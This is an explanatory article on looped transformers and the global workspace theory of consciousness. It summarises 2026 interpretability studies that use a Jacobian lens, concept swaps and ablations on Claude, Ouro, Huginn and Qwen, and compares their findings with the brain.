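Even if the stages repeat, the loops need not all carry out the same operation. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow a path through a graph in which each node points to one other node. The model has to name the node eight steps from the start. In some examples it moved one step per loop, but in others it moved about two steps per loop, and once it reached the target it stayed there.

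The researchers then froze the model and inserted a trained linear map before one extra loop. With one map, the loop moved one step further in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it. With another map, the same loop moved two steps in 98.2% of cases. The map acts on each token separately, so it can't look up the path on its own. The frozen layers must already have been able to move either one or two steps, and the activation entering the loop determined which they did.

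This control did not last. When Wu and colleagues used the one-step map three times in a row, accuracy fell to 56.3%. With the two-step map, it fell to 23.6%. A loop therefore lets a model reuse an operation, but does not guarantee that the output will be suitable input for the next round.

### A workspace without loops

A related question is whether a feedforward model can perform functions that neuroscientists associate with the brain's loops. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised, mostly independent processors. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. In this theory, recurrent connections sustain the workspace.

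In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude models have representations with functions similar to those of a global workspace. The researchers take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, reads an activation by its average effect on what the model will say. For each layer l they computed

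> J_l = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t), with t′ ≥ t

over 1,000 texts. The derivative measures how a small change at token t of layer l would change the last layer at that token or a later one. The score for a word y is then

> norm( J_l·h_l )·g(y)

If J_l leaves the activation unchanged, the method is the same as the logit lens. Hernandez and colleagues used similar derivatives for one relation at a time, such as that between countries and their capitals. Averaging the derivatives over many texts instead shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The resulting lens gives each word a direction in every layer, but covers only concepts the model can express in a single token.

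For the question about the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the component along the direction for "spider" with one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we would expect changing them to change the output. It is more informative that the change had no effect on some tasks. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must have another representation of the language that it uses for ordinary writing.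 The test used only eight passages, but the difference between the tasks was large.

Using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of content between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Within this range, concepts tended to persist from one token to the next. After it, the lens mostly showed the next word. Readings from the first third of the model were too noisy to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that this could be a limitation of the lens, and that part of the workspace could lie earlier.

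They therefore ran a test that did not depend on the lens. They completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of the token vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to the activation for one country as the mixture changed, then switched abruptly to that for the other. This supports the idea that the model commits to one interpretation at about that depth, but it does not rule out abstract content in earlier layers.

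To find out what the workspace does, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice answering nearly unaffected. The model also did much better on maths problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once. This fits the view that text can replace some of what a model would otherwise hold in its activations.

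When a language model calculates without writing out the steps, the calculation uses up layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 as the top result in Claude Opus 4.5 about 71% of the way through the layers. The next result, 42, followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. This order is consistent with successive layers acting like successive steps in a loop. The lateness of 49 also suggests that this model had little room for another step.

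### Reading concepts across loops

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, looked for the same kind of workspace in two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, and in the feedforward model Qwen3.6-27B. The version of Ouro they used applies 48 layers four times, and its training rewards good predictions at the end of every loop.

By the end of the third loop, Ouro's most likely next word already matched its final prediction for 92% of tokens, so most of the computation seems to be complete by then, at least for ordinary Wikipedia text. But an average over such text is weak evidence about hard cases. For 47 + 38, the answer became stable in the middle layers only in the fourth loop. Ouro's component for estimating when to stop also assigned a 49% probability to the fourth loop. Wang and Reid take this as support for early convergence, but it means the model would use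 all four loops about half the time.

Concepts remained readable in later loops. For a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first loop contained only words such as "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and stayed readable in the third and fourth. The lens also changed little between loops. In Ouro, the matrices J_l for corresponding places in different loops had an average cosine of 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs of matrices. In Huginn, two lenses fitted for different loops were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9991.

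A concept that is linearly readable in every loop may still change between loops. When Wang and Reid used their lens to carry the activation from the middle of Ouro's second loop to the middle of the third, "Italy" disappeared, although both places contained it. They suggest that each loop turns its results into a prediction of the next word, and the following loop works out the concept again. Their evidence for this comes from a single riddle. The lens is also an average of derivatives, so a different linear map might still carry the concept across.

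Interventions support the idea that later loops rebuild concepts, though they could repair only minor damage. Swapping one concept for another in the second loop alone changed Ouro's answer as intended in 21% of trials, compared with 38% when the swap covered all the remaining loops. Removing a single concept from the second loop changed none of the 42 answers tested, but removing ten directions there left only 6 unchanged.

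Huginn has no memory of an answer that can last without the input. It receives the original input again in every loop and continually recomputes the answer from it, so an answer that appears in the second or third loop remains readable through all sixteen. When Wang and Reid removed the input after the seventh loop, the answer's typical rank among possible words fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and soon to chance. When they substituted a different question's input, the model switched to the new question's answer in all 30 tests.

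The feedforward Qwen model reproduced only some of the Claude results. Swapping concepts changed Qwen's answers in 42% of trials, close to Claude's 40% on the same type of test. But the lens recovered less than one word from a list that Qwen was supposed to remember, compared with about 25 in Claude. Wang and Reid attribute the low count to the lens, because another way of reading the same activations recovered roughly two or three times as many words.

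### What differs from the brain

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, compared Anthropic's results with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They found many similarities, including a limited capacity and the use of the same content for many purposes. Their assessment is not fully independent, because it followed several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which added experiments in response.

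They describe the near absence of self-sustaining recurrent activity in language models as "a key difference". The brain stays active without any input, in patterns that change during sleep and anaesthesia, whereas a language model computes only when someone runs it. In the brain, a stimulus that becomes conscious also triggers ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity after about 250 ms. Ignition amplifies activity in several areas, including those that first processed the stimulus. A late layer of a transformer cannot amplify activity in earlier layers, because their activations are already fixed.

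Dehaene and Naccache mention two features of language models that may reduce the difference. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and the text a model writes becomes part of its later input, which forms a loop. Each replaces only part of recurrence. The layers can pass on rich activations but allow only a limited number of steps. Writing text allows many more steps, though only the words return to the first layer.

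Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to have neurons that specialise in broadcasting, with long connections between distant areas, whereas Claude's workspace consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. Claude's capacity of about 25 active words also seems larger than the three or four items that human working memory holds, but many of those words are related, and a later analysis found only about six separate ideas in total.

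Memory over time is harder to compare. According to the theory, people need conscious access to link two events a second or two apart. Dehaene and Naccache proposed a similar test for Claude, and the Anthropic team tried sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river". In preliminary results, removing the workspace made Claude worse at linking the two words when other words separated them, but not when they were adjacent. This result may have a different cause than in people, because Claude can look up "violin" with attention at any time, while the human brain has to keep the first event active during the gap.

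Ignition can be compared more directly between models with and without loops. Wang and Reid repeated the experiment with mixtures of two concepts and measured how much of the mixing range the response needed to go from 10% to 90%. This transition took up 10% of the range in Qwen, which has no loops, and 55% in Ouro, which has them. They could not detect a transition in Huginn, which also has loops. This is the opposite of what we would expect if loops made the switch abrupt. It does not show that loops make the switch less abrupt, because Qwen is about ten times as large as Ouro and was trained differently. In a version of Ouro with further training on reasoning and the same number of loops, the transition took up only 20% of the range.
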